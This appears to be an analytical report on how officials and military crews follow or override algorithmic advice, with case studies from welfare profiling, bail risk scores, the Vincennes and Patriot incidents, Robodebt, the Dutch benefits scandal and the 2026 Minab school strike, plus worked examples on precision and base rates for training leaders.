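Officials can treat groups unequally even when the algorithm advising them does not. One way this can happen is "selective adherence", which means following advice when it fits a stereotype and setting it aside when it doesn't. Suppose a fraud tool flags 100 claimants from each of two ethnic groups and is right equally often about both, but caseworkers investigate 80 of those flagged in one group and 50 in the other. An auditor who tests only the tool would miss this difference.

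Experiments in the Netherlands tested whether people are more inclined to follow advice from an algorithm than from a human expert. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, others that a human expert had. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm, so the researchers found no automation bias. This comparison can't show whether participants trusted both kinds of adviser too much.

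Another experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference. When the researchers repeated the test with Dutch civil servants, they found no selective adherence. This was soon after the childcare benefits scandal had made discrimination by algorithm a national issue, so the civil servants may have been unusually alert to it.

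Evidence from real decisions is mixed too. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study by Albright of bail in Kentucky, where the gap between black and white defendants grew after judges began to use risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no increase in racial disparities statewide, but an increase in the courts where the scores had most influence. Judges there were more likely to be lenient with a white defendant than with a black defendant who had the same high score. The Allegheny call workers showed no such pattern by race or neighbourhood poverty.

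These court results show that an agency has to compare how often its staff follow the tool for each group, as well as check how often the tool is right. They don't prove that judges acted on stereotypes, since the defendants may have differed in ways missing from the records.

### Unemployed people in Poland

*What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska, 2020) describes how Polish job centres used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Part of the data came from an interview. The questions sounded open, but clerks had to choose from fixed answers. The question "What is the main obstacle for returning to the job market" had 22, according to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin. About 2 per cent of people were placed in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent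 in the third, which gave them the least chance of help. Single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third profile.

Clerks could change the computed profile but seldom did, even though many probably did not trust it. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports an official evaluation in which 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed.

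The government argued that the algorithm would standardise assessments across the country, and this aim may have discouraged clerks from changing a profile. Each change makes assessments less uniform, so a manager may see it as a failure to follow the system, even if it is right for the person being assessed.

The rate of changes is also an imperfect measure of clerks' influence. A clerk who disagreed with the likely result could have picked a different answer from the list of 22, and the records would show no override.

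According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, profiling took away the right of appeal from people in the third profile, though many people complained under general administrative law. The most serious challenge came when Poland's Human Rights Commissioner took the system to the constitutional court, mainly because parliament had not set out in law what data the tool could use.

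### Why the results differ

Call workers in Pittsburgh corrected many wrong scores, while clerks in Poland left almost every result unchanged. These offices differed in many ways, so comparing them can suggest causes but can't isolate one.

Independent information is probably the most important factor in whether officials can disagree with an algorithm. The Allegheny call workers could hear a frightened neighbour and look up the family's history. A Polish clerk knew about a person largely from the same interview that fed the algorithm, so she had little basis for disagreeing with the result.

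People need time to use that information. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that call workers had time to inspect the records. A judge who hears dozens of cases in a morning may have a full file on each but no time to read it.

Fear of blame can push officials toward harsher or more lenient decisions. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they suffer more if they release someone who reoffends than if they jail someone who wouldn't have. Virginia's tool for sex offenders could recommend longer sentences for those with high scores but couldn't recommend shorter ones for anyone, yet sex offenders' sentences fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges felt safer giving a shorter sentence when they could point to a low score.

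Fear of blame doesn't explain everything. In a Maryland study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, clerical errors had made some sentencing recommendations too harsh and others too lenient. Judges tended to discount the harsh ones and, for violent offences, to follow the lenient ones. The Allegheny call workers did the opposite and mostly corrected scores that were too low. Officials may be best at catching errors that go against their own inclinations. If so, an agency should look for uncorrected errors in the direction its staff prefer.

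Rules that apply only to overrides make it harder to reject a tool's advice than to follow it. In Allegheny, call workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged report but not to investigate it. They and their supervisors still closed about a third of flagged reports, but the rule may have led them to investigate some doubtful cases. Requiring a written reason only for overrides does the same. An agency that wants considered decisions could also require a short reason in a random sample of cases where staff followed the tool.

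### Does human oversight protect people?

Many governments respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them, as European law now does for high-risk AI. Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that these policies have two faults. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably correct an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. Second, if officials assume that people can, the policy creates a false sense of security. An agency may then adopt a tool it would otherwise have rejected, and if the tool does harm, the vendor and policymakers can blame the person overseeing it.

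The Allegheny study, published a year earlier, is the best evidence against the claim that people can't correct errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also find no sign that judges over-rely on risk scores, since judges override them so often. But judges can override scores often without overseeing them well. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked separately at cases in which the judge could have overruled the PSA, and found no significant evidence that seeing its advice made those overrides more accurate. In Kentucky, overrides helped widen a racial gap.

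The Dane County results can support either side, depending on the comparison. The judge's decisions were better than the formula's would have been, so keeping a judge in charge protected some defendants from unnecessary bail. But the judge did just as well without the formula, so human oversight mostly protected people from a tool the court did not need.

Green's point about false security holds even when staff catch errors. The call workers in Allegheny corrected many cases, but their corrections don't seem to have revealed the software fault that caused the errors. A director who looked only at the outcomes might have thought the tool was working well. In Poland, a minister could have cited the clerks' power to change a profile as a safeguard, although the clerks hardly used it. It is much harder to measure how often such assurances lead governments to adopt bad tools, and this part of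 the argument rests more on reasoning about incentives than on data.

Green (2022) proposes "institutional oversight". Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and approve or reject it. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency because, unlike a defendant, it can run an experiment.

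Approving a tool in advance has limits. Virginia's legislature introduced risk scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison, but judges used them in a way that left imprisonment unchanged. In Allegheny, even a good trial before adoption would have missed the fault, because it affected the tool's live data. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* proposes assessing human control continuously, and warns that untested oversight could leave people worse off. Agencies need both advance approval and continuous assessment, and continuous assessment takes less work than it sounds. Allegheny, for example, already had the records it needed to compare displayed scores with correct ones and to see what its staff had done with each.

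### Language models in casework

Welfare agencies are now adding chatbots built on language models to older rule-based systems. AUTO-WELF (2025), a brief from a research project on automated welfare, describes caseworkers who must keep adjusting to new systems while their tasks and responsibilities change.

Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a language model in place of the Dane County judge and found that it classified defendants less accurately than the judge. The test dates from 2024, so it is a poor guide to current models. The model also decided alone, whereas a court is more likely to use one to summarise a file or draft an order for a judge to sign.

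Studies of risk scores can't settle how officials will treat summaries written by a model, but they do suggest a risk. The Allegheny call workers could catch errors in the scores because they still consulted the records. A caseworker who reads a model's summary instead of the file loses that check. If the summary leaves out a previous injury, she has nothing to compare it with, and her decision may look reasonable to anyone who reviews it from the same summary.

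## What part have senior decisions played in known failures?

Senior leaders set the conditions under which a judge works with a risk score or an analyst works with a ranked list of targets. They decide how fast the work must go, how many people do it and what the software may do without human approval. Inquiries into five failures show how such decisions can contribute to harm. The inquiries can't show how often this happens, because people rarely investigate offices where similar decisions caused no trouble. Only two of the five cases involve what people now call AI, and the other three involve simple arithmetic or air-defence software that followed fixed rules.

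### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian speedboats at the time. It carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles towards them.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the Vincennes' crew misread the Aegis data and concluded that it was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter (*Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, Los Angeles Times). Captain Will Rogers ordered the launch of two missiles, which destroyed the airliner nine miles away. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) treats the case as an example of bias against automation, because Aegis worked correctly and the crew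 failed to take in what it displayed.

Later accounts help explain the crew's mistake. Aircraft identify themselves by radio, and military aircraft can send a signal called Mode II that airliners do not use. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, an operator picked up a Mode II signal from a plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas and wrongly linked it to the airliner taking off. Aegis also detected the airliner's civilian signal, but the officer in charge of air defence knew that Iranian military aircraft sent both kinds. He had a sailor check the published flight schedule, which involved two time zones. The room was dark and the flight was late, and the sailor reported that no flight was due. Rogers then heard that an Iranian F-14 fighter had taken off.

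The crew fitted their computer's data into a story that a radio signal and a flight schedule both seemed to support, rather than simply disbelieving the computer.

The system's design may have added to the confusion. Aegis gives each aircraft a track number, and *The Vicennes incident*, a later reanalysis of the Navy's data, explores whether the numbers of Flight 655 and another aircraft were swapped. If so, a sailor who looked up the wrong number could have read out accurate information about the wrong plane, which the paper offers only as a possible explanation for the reports of a descent.

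It was still possible to identify the aircraft correctly. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* compares the recorded data with the crew's reports, and notes that another American ship, USS Sides, identified the aircraft as non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired.

There is less evidence about senior decisions. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* reported that the crew had completed a full year of Aegis training, including simulated combat, but had never faced the pressure of a real battle. They had also received warnings of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, a year earlier. Leaders chose the training and passed on the warnings, but it is hard to say how much either contributed.

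A Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote shows how leaders can settle doubtful cases in advance. It warns crews that the identification equipment may malfunction and advises them to send aircraft to look at the contact. But if time is short and the contact doesn't reply correctly, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy". The manual shows that the Navy could emphasise human judgment and still tell its sailors what to conclude when they had no time to judge, though it dates from 1991 and so can't explain what the Vincennes crew did.

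The official inquiry into the downing of Iran Air Flight 655 found little fault with the equipment. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that Navy leaders had feared for weeks that Aegis, already controversial, would be blamed. The recorded data support the finding that it tracked the airliner correctly. But an accurate display can still be hard to read in a dark room during a gun battle, and the buyer is partly responsible for that. The crew also received little of the formal blame. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the covering memoranda approve the findings as amended and direct the commander of US forces in the region to withdraw an administrative censure.

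### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot system does much the same job on land as Aegis does at sea. Both let commanders choose how much of the work to automate, and neither was AI in the current sense. Kahn and colleagues compare their settings, which come down to four arrangements:

| Setting | What the software does | What is left to the crew |
|---|---|---|
| **Manual identification** | Tracks the object | Decide whether it is friendly, unknown or hostile, and whether to fire |
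| **Automatic identification** | Also labels the object | Check the label and decide whether to fire |
| **Semi-automatic engagement** | Also picks out threatening targets | Approve each shot |
| **Automatic engagement** | Also fires at anything that meets set criteria | Stop a shot in time |

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot missile system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In one, friendly forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system. In the other two, Patriot misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died.

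Army guidance from 2002 had made automatic engagement the default because crews have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics said the Army's training relied more on rote drills than on judgment, and Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War gave crews further reason to trust it. They learned to react quickly and not to question the system. In some of the 2003 incidents, the battery was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved firing at a target that the system had wrongly identified.

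In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a series of human and machine failures. According to Kahn and colleagues, its review found that Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software did not suit the mission.

The mission matters because it affects what share of alarms are false. Suppose the software recognises every enemy missile but mistakes 1 in 100 friendly aircraft for a threat. In a war with 100 missiles and 100 friendly aircraft, it raises 101 alarms, of which one is false. In a war with 10 missiles and 1,000 friendly aircraft, it raises 20 alarms, of which 10 are false. A crew that immediately approves every shot would do well in the first war, but in the second, half of its shots would be at its own side, even though the software is equally accurate. A headquarters that plans the air campaign knows roughly how many friendly aircraft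 will fly, while a crew inside a battery may not. Senior officers should therefore choose the default setting and revisit it for each campaign.

The Navy runs Aegis differently. Several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. The manuals stress that equipment fails and that the people on watch are responsible. Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's rules, training and staffing can build in a bias towards the machine or the human.

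That conclusion is plausible, but a few disasters in two services are much weaker evidence than an experiment. Ships and land batteries face different threats, and both systems have worked successfully for decades. The Vincennes disaster also shows that favouring human decisions does not in itself make a system safe.

Kahn and colleagues use two civilian cases to illustrate other sources of automation bias. They compare Airbus and Boeing cockpits to illustrate faulty design, and find that even highly trained pilots can make mistakes when an interface conveys information badly. They illustrate users' misunderstanding with Tesla's Autopilot, which assists drivers but doesn't replace them. In the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts.

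In the weeks before the Tesla crash, the company's president tested Autopilot himself and wrote in an email that he had missed motorway exits because he was absorbed in calls and messages. The US road safety regulator later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse" apparently played a role, and said that the design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. A company that can foresee its users' inattention is partly responsible for it. Tesla recalled two million vehicles in December 2023 and added more alerts through a software update, but it did not require any training.

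A third civilian case, which Kahn and colleagues mention briefly, is closer to government. The UK Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 branch postmasters because a faulty accounting system, which did not use AI, showed money missing. Managers preferred to believe that hundreds of postmasters were thieves rather than that the software was wrong. Most postmasters could do little about it because the people who believed the software could also prosecute them.

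### Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare. In 2013 it began using a model trained on past cases to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that these staff were not told why an application had scored highly. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory.

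A reviewer could examine an applicant's documents but couldn't tell whether the score reflected a missing invoice or a foreign passport. Call workers in Allegheny County weren't given reasons for the scores either, but they could compare each score with what the caller told them.

In the Netherlands, a harsh rule made any mistake far more costly. Parents had to pay a share of their childcare costs, and a parent who couldn't prove that she had paid all of her share could lose the whole benefit. For example, a parent who had received €10,000 and was €300 short on her share might have to repay the full €10,000. The caseworker who found the €300 gap was right about the facts, and the damage came from the authority's demand for full repayment.

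In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), the parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts, which had upheld the strict reading of the law for years. The government resigned a month later. The model did not cause all of the harm, since many parents came under suspicion through investigations of childcare agencies instead. If ministers had removed the model but kept the strict rule, families would still have faced ruinous debts over small mistakes.

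### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and used no AI. It took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it equally among the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income they had declared while on benefits. If the figures did not match and the person could not prove that their own were right, the government demanded money back.

Averaging annual income is flawed because Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, and many people on benefits have irregular work. Suppose a woman earns nothing for six months while on benefits, then earns A$26,000 in the rest of the year. Averaging makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the thirteen for which she correctly reported no income.

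The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, traced the failure to decisions that officials and ministers made before the scheme began. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the scheme's method of averaging income did not fit the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 indicated that no new legislation was needed. The commission found that the minister responsible, Scott Morrison, had allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding that he rejects. An outside law firm raised the same problem in draft advice in 2018, and the department left it as a draft.

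Robodebt also removed the people who might have caught the errors. Staff had previously asked employers for payroll details when the figures didn't match. The scheme passed this work to the recipients, some of whom had to find years-old payslips. At least one compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, warned her superiors that the debts were wrong, but the scheme continued. The Federal Court later put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from roughly 433,000 people.

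Automation bias explains very little of this. Some staff understood the error, and lawyers had identified the legal problem before the scheme began. Training caseworkers to question software would have helped little, because they already had good reasons to question it and no power to stop the letters. The people who most needed to understand averaging were cabinet members and the people who briefed them, and it requires only school arithmetic.

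### Maven and the school in Minab

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran is the only one of these cases to involve current AI, and it has the least reliable public record. Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted communications on one screen. It can also classify targets and recommend weapons. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven uses Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer as saying that Maven also identified the unit best placed to carry out each strike.

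In earlier conflicts, staff could spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets and checking that each one served the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven helped them do much of this in minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, and the Associated Press (2026) said in July that there was still no final account of the attack.

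The Pentagon began a full investigation in March and had not published its report by late October. Officials intended to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Public information about the findings comes mostly from officials who spoke anonymously. Many of the articles repeat the same Bloomberg investigation, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

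#### What the records contained

The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The main American database for targeting still listed the site as military. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that analysts had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a separate system not connected to that database.

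NDTV also relays a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. But a commercial image from 2018 already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The published accounts don't establish whether the officials had an older or poorer image or failed to recognise the school in one that showed it.

The school had its own website, so anyone who looked it up could have found it. An analyst who saw only the database entry had no reason to suspect an error, but would have had a good chance of catching it given time to search for each building on the list.

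Reports give two accounts of why nobody caught the old intelligence before the Minab school strike. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which draws on Bloomberg, says some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on AI and expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which would be an error of omission. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-check old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency".

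These accounts call for different remedies. If staff wrongly believed that Maven was checking the age of the data, someone needed to tell them what it did not check. If officials dismissed the warnings, they already knew about the risk, and their superiors needed to forbid them from going ahead. Both accounts could be true, because different people may have used different software. The public will need the full investigation to know what happened.

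#### What leaders had decided

The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials involved in the investigation told the Los Angeles Times that this demand left less time to finalise targets.

The Pentagon had also cut the teams that map where civilians are and propose safer ways to carry out a strike. No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site, according to officials whom Zee News quotes second-hand.

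Under US doctrine, commanders can order "target vetting", an optional further check on whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it is unclear whether this vetting took place, though a former senior intelligence official said that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

Some of the causes predated the war. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the failures went back years and involved several layers. The military had kept a targeting database that could not receive an analyst's correction from another system, and no operator could have fixed that on the day.

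#### How much of this was AI?

More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the Minab school as a target. The public still has no official answer. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site, but this account is second-hand. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. The admiral who heads Central Command has said that humans kept the final authority over what to hit.

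Some people familiar with the events reject the focus on AI altogether. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former military officials who blamed old data that people had compiled and fed into Maven. The Washington Post (2026) also reported early on that an intelligence error had probably caused the strike. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

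The wrong database entry would have misled staff working with paper maps too, so AI did not create the original error. More accurate image recognition might not have prevented the strike either, because the mistake was about what the site was used for. But blaming "humans" doesn't identify who was responsible, because people also decided how to use Maven. An analyst may make one mistake by trusting an outdated entry, but commanders make many such mistakes more likely when they use the time saved by software to strike more targets instead of checking each one. If the anonymous officials are right, that kind of command decision was at least part of the problem.

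After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the function told Bloomberg that it had already found some. The addition is sensible, but nobody has shown that it would have flagged the school. It could also encourage the habit officials complained about, because staff who expect software to catch stale data have even less reason to check it themselves.

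The legal criticism is mostly aimed above the individual analyst. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. The White House dismissed the body behind the mission. Human Rights Watch argued in March that the United States had failed to take all feasible precautions, and its Washington director said that the attack "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". Which precautions are feasible depends partly on how much time and staff a force gives itself. A check that is impossible in a one-day rush may be easy if the campaign starts a few days later.

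### How much judgment is left to the operator

Suppose a headquarters has a list of 1,000 targets, and an analyst needs half an hour to check the history of each. Twenty analysts working twelve-hour shifts can check 480 in a day. If the commander wants to strike all 1,000 tomorrow, 520 will go unchecked, however careful and well trained the analysts are. Software that produces the list in minutes instead of hours doesn't change this, because the checking still takes as long. The commander can wait another day or so, find more analysts, or strike fewer targets, while the analysts can only choose which 520 to leave unchecked.

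Leaders can restrict their staff's judgment without rushing anyone. The Dutch repayment rule gave reviewers little room to be lenient about small mistakes, and Robodebt removed most of the reviewers. A default setting has a similar effect. In automatic mode, a Patriot system fires unless the crew intervenes, rather than waiting for the crew to fire as it does in manual mode.

The Vincennes fits this pattern least well. Its crew had correct data and the authority to hold fire, and the main thing they lacked was calm. Leaders could perhaps have prepared them better, but the record doesn't show that any particular decision from above prevented them from using their own judgment.

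Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an advocacy group, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in use. This is nearly true for operators, who can't redesign a database or hire colleagues in the middle of a campaign, but much less true for their superiors. The Army could have changed Patriot's default mode with an order, and Australian ministers could have ended income averaging at any time in the scheme's four years. Palantir changed Maven within months of the strike. Testing before purchase is valuable, but it can't detect a commander's later decision to triple the number of targets.

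Leaders also influence what anyone learns about a failure afterwards. The clearest evidence about senior decisions comes from the Netherlands and Australia, where a parliamentary committee and a royal commission could question ministers and top officials under oath. In the military cases, the armed forces mostly investigated themselves. Their inquiries may have been honest, but a naval officer investigating a crew can more easily ask why a sailor misread a screen than why the government sent the ship. Australians know what government lawyers advised about Robodebt before cabinet approved it, but the public does not yet know whether anyone vetted the Minab target or, if nobody did, who decided to proceed without vetting.

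## What should nontechnical leaders be taught, and does the teaching work?

Much of what leaders need to know about AI is no harder than the arithmetic that would have exposed Robodebt.

Suppose an army flies drones over a region with 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which are missile launchers. A classifier (software that sorts objects into types) correctly labels 95 per cent of the launchers and 95 per cent of the other vehicles.

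| | Flagged as launchers | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Launchers** | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| **Other vehicles** | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| **All vehicles** | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The classifier is right about 9,500 of the 10,000 vehicles, so its accuracy is 95 per cent. But only 95 of the 590 vehicles it flags are launchers, so its precision is 16 per cent. A commander who struck every flagged vehicle would hit about five lorries, tractors or buses for every launcher. Accuracy is a poor guide here because launchers are so rare that software that never flagged anything would be 99 per cent accurate.

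One of the war-college officers in Lushenko's survey asked for "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from strike systems with no human to hold accountable. This classifier would need only a slight improvement to meet that standard if the officer meant accuracy, but a very large one if the officer meant precision. To reach 95 per cent precision while still finding 95 launchers, it could flag only 5 of the other vehicles, or about 1 in 2,000, compared with 1 in 20 at present.

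In the survey comment, the officer clearly wanted very few wrong strikes. But if a contract used the same words, a supplier could satisfy it with the classifier in the table. Lushenko's explanations don't make clear which measure his respondents had in mind. In 2024 he took high precision to imply a low false positive rate, which is the share of other vehicles that the software wrongly flags. For the classifier in the table, that rate is only 5 per cent, yet 84 per cent of its flags are wrong. The officers trusted systems with "maximum" precision more than those with "moderate" precision, but two officers who gave the same rating may have been imagining very different systems.

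### What to ask about a system

A supplier could honestly advertise this classifier as 95 per cent precise if its engineers tested it on 100 launchers and 100 other vehicles, because it would flag 95 of the launchers and 5 of the others. Precision falls to 16 per cent in the region because other vehicles outnumber launchers by 99 to 1. Among 10,000 vehicles, precision would be 68 per cent if 1,000 were launchers, but about 2 per cent if only 10 were. A leader who asks what the supplier tested the system on therefore needs to hear how common the targets were, as well as where and in what season the tests took place.

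She needs to know how the system fails as well as how often. The 495 false alarms could be spread evenly over every kind of vehicle, or 300 of them could be one model of bus. In the second case, she could double the precision of the remaining list, from 16 to 33 per cent, by ordering that model set aside until someone has checked it. She should ask the same about the five missed launchers. If all five were under camouflage nets, the enemy can hide its other launchers by buying more nets.

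Leaders also need to be taught that the meaning of a classifier's score depends on how common the target is. Suppose the supplier adjusted the scores on the test with equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles, so that 90 per cent of the objects scoring 90 were launchers. A launcher is then nine times as likely as another vehicle to get that score. The region has 99 other vehicles for every launcher, so for every 9 launchers that score 90, 99 other vehicles do too. An object that scores 90 there has about an 8 per cent chance of being a launcher. Instead of doing this calculation, a leader can ask how many of last month's objects with a score of 90 turned out to be launchers.

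Finally, she has to decide in advance when her staff should stop using the system. If 16 flags in 100 are normally right, a drop to 13 in one batch of 100 is probably chance, but a drop to 5 suggests that either the launchers have left or the classifier has become worse. A flag is less worth acting on in either case, but the unit needs an engineer only if the classifier has become worse. It can check this by running the classifier on vehicles whose type it already knows.

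The US Army War College's *Trusting AI* has a longer list of criteria for judging a model, which includes accuracy, reliability, safety, objectivity, resilience, explainability and security. These all matter to a buyer, but a commander with only an hour would do better to start with the table of launchers, because without it she may misread the accuracy figure at the top of the list.

### What different roles need

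A December 2019 law required the Pentagon to write a strategy for teaching service members about AI, covering subjects from AI design and coding to ethics, bias and the technology's weaknesses. Williams (2020), then an Air Force major on a fellowship, points out in *A DOD Education Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* that Congress did not say who should learn all this. A general who learned to code would still not know whether a supplier had tested its system in conditions like those in her area of operations.

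A 2020 strategy from the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) sorts people into six groups by whether they lead, drive, create, employ, facilitate or embed AI. DefenseScoop's *JAIC piloting artificial intelligence education for DOD* reports that the centre then piloted training for these groups. A JAIC official expected "hundreds of thousands" of the department's nearly three million people to eventually receive some training.

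Williams uses an earlier model, which a national commission on AI developed with JAIC and a Pentagon advisory board. It is more useful here because it separates three kinds of nontechnical staff. The military had not officially adopted the model when he wrote. The last column of the table applies the model to the launcher classifier.

| Role | Examples | What the model expects them to know | A question they should ask |
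|---|---|---|---|
| **Tactical leader** | Battalion commander, programme manager | How the AI reaches decisions in their setting, where its errors come from, basic data management, ethics of tactical use | Which local vehicles does it confuse with launchers? |
| **Strategic leader** | Head of US Central Command, deputy assistant secretary of defence | Basics and ethics of the AI life cycle, how organisations develop software | How many flagged vehicles can our staff check in a day? |
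| **Support role** | Contracting officer, lawyer, human resources specialist | Software purchasing, limits and rights attached to data, how to judge an AI specialist's qualifications | Will the supplier test it on our mix of vehicles, and who owns the results? |

Under the model, tactical leaders should understand the sources of failures and errors, but this isn't listed for strategic leaders. It may be implied in "basics", but it is strange not to list it explicitly. One of the model's examples of a strategic leader is the head of Central Command. Leaders at or above that level set the pace and staffing of a campaign, and if they don't know how often a system is wrong, they can't judge how much checking it needs.

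*An AI-Ready Military Workforce* (Cruickshank, 2023) divides the forces into five layers. Ordinary users are by far the largest group. Above them are leaders and acquisition staff, then technicians who maintain models, then "functionaries" who build small custom tools for their units, and then a few experts. Each layer needs more technical skill than the one below, costs more to train and has fewer people, although management skills don't follow this order. Cruickshank, a researcher at West Point, compares this to military medicine, in which every soldier learns first aid but few people perform surgery.

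He would begin with leaders and acquisition staff, because buyers decide what everyone else must use. Leaders should learn enough about AI to recognise problems it could solve. Buyers should be able to evaluate a supplier's proposal. Those who test systems need more technical skill than those who manage contracts.

This order makes sense, but Cruickshank's account of what leaders should learn emphasises finding uses for AI, and he leaves noticing malfunctions to users. Someone taught mainly to spot opportunities is better prepared to accept a supplier's proposal than to reject it. A benefits agency could make the same mistake if it taught caseworkers how fraud scores can go wrong but taught the director who sets the threshold only what the software can do.

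### Being warned and seeing it happen

People who know that a system can fail may still not notice when it does. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair.

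The students first spent a session learning to find faults by hand. On another day they practised with the aid. The researchers warned all of them that the aid could fail and told them to check it. The aid worked perfectly throughout practice for half the students, but for the other half it failed to report two faults out of ten. After each round, an experimenter told this second group how well they had detected the faults.

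Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80 per cent failed to catch that fault before conditions became extremely critical, compared with 18 per cent of those who had practised with a failing aid. Each group had about a dozen people, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

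When the aid later missed another fault, the two groups did about equally well, with 22 and 18 per cent failing to catch it. The first group had apparently learned from a single real failure what the second had learned through practice. Learning from a failure does little harm in a simulator, but a Patriot crew that learns this way in war may already have shot down a friendly aircraft.

The benefit of practice was also narrow. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 74 per cent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who had practised with missed alarms had learned to watch for them. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more carefully, but they did not watch the system more closely while the aid was quiet. A targeting course therefore needs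 to include both kinds of error, because showing officers a farm lorry labelled as a launcher may do nothing to make them look for launchers missing from the list.

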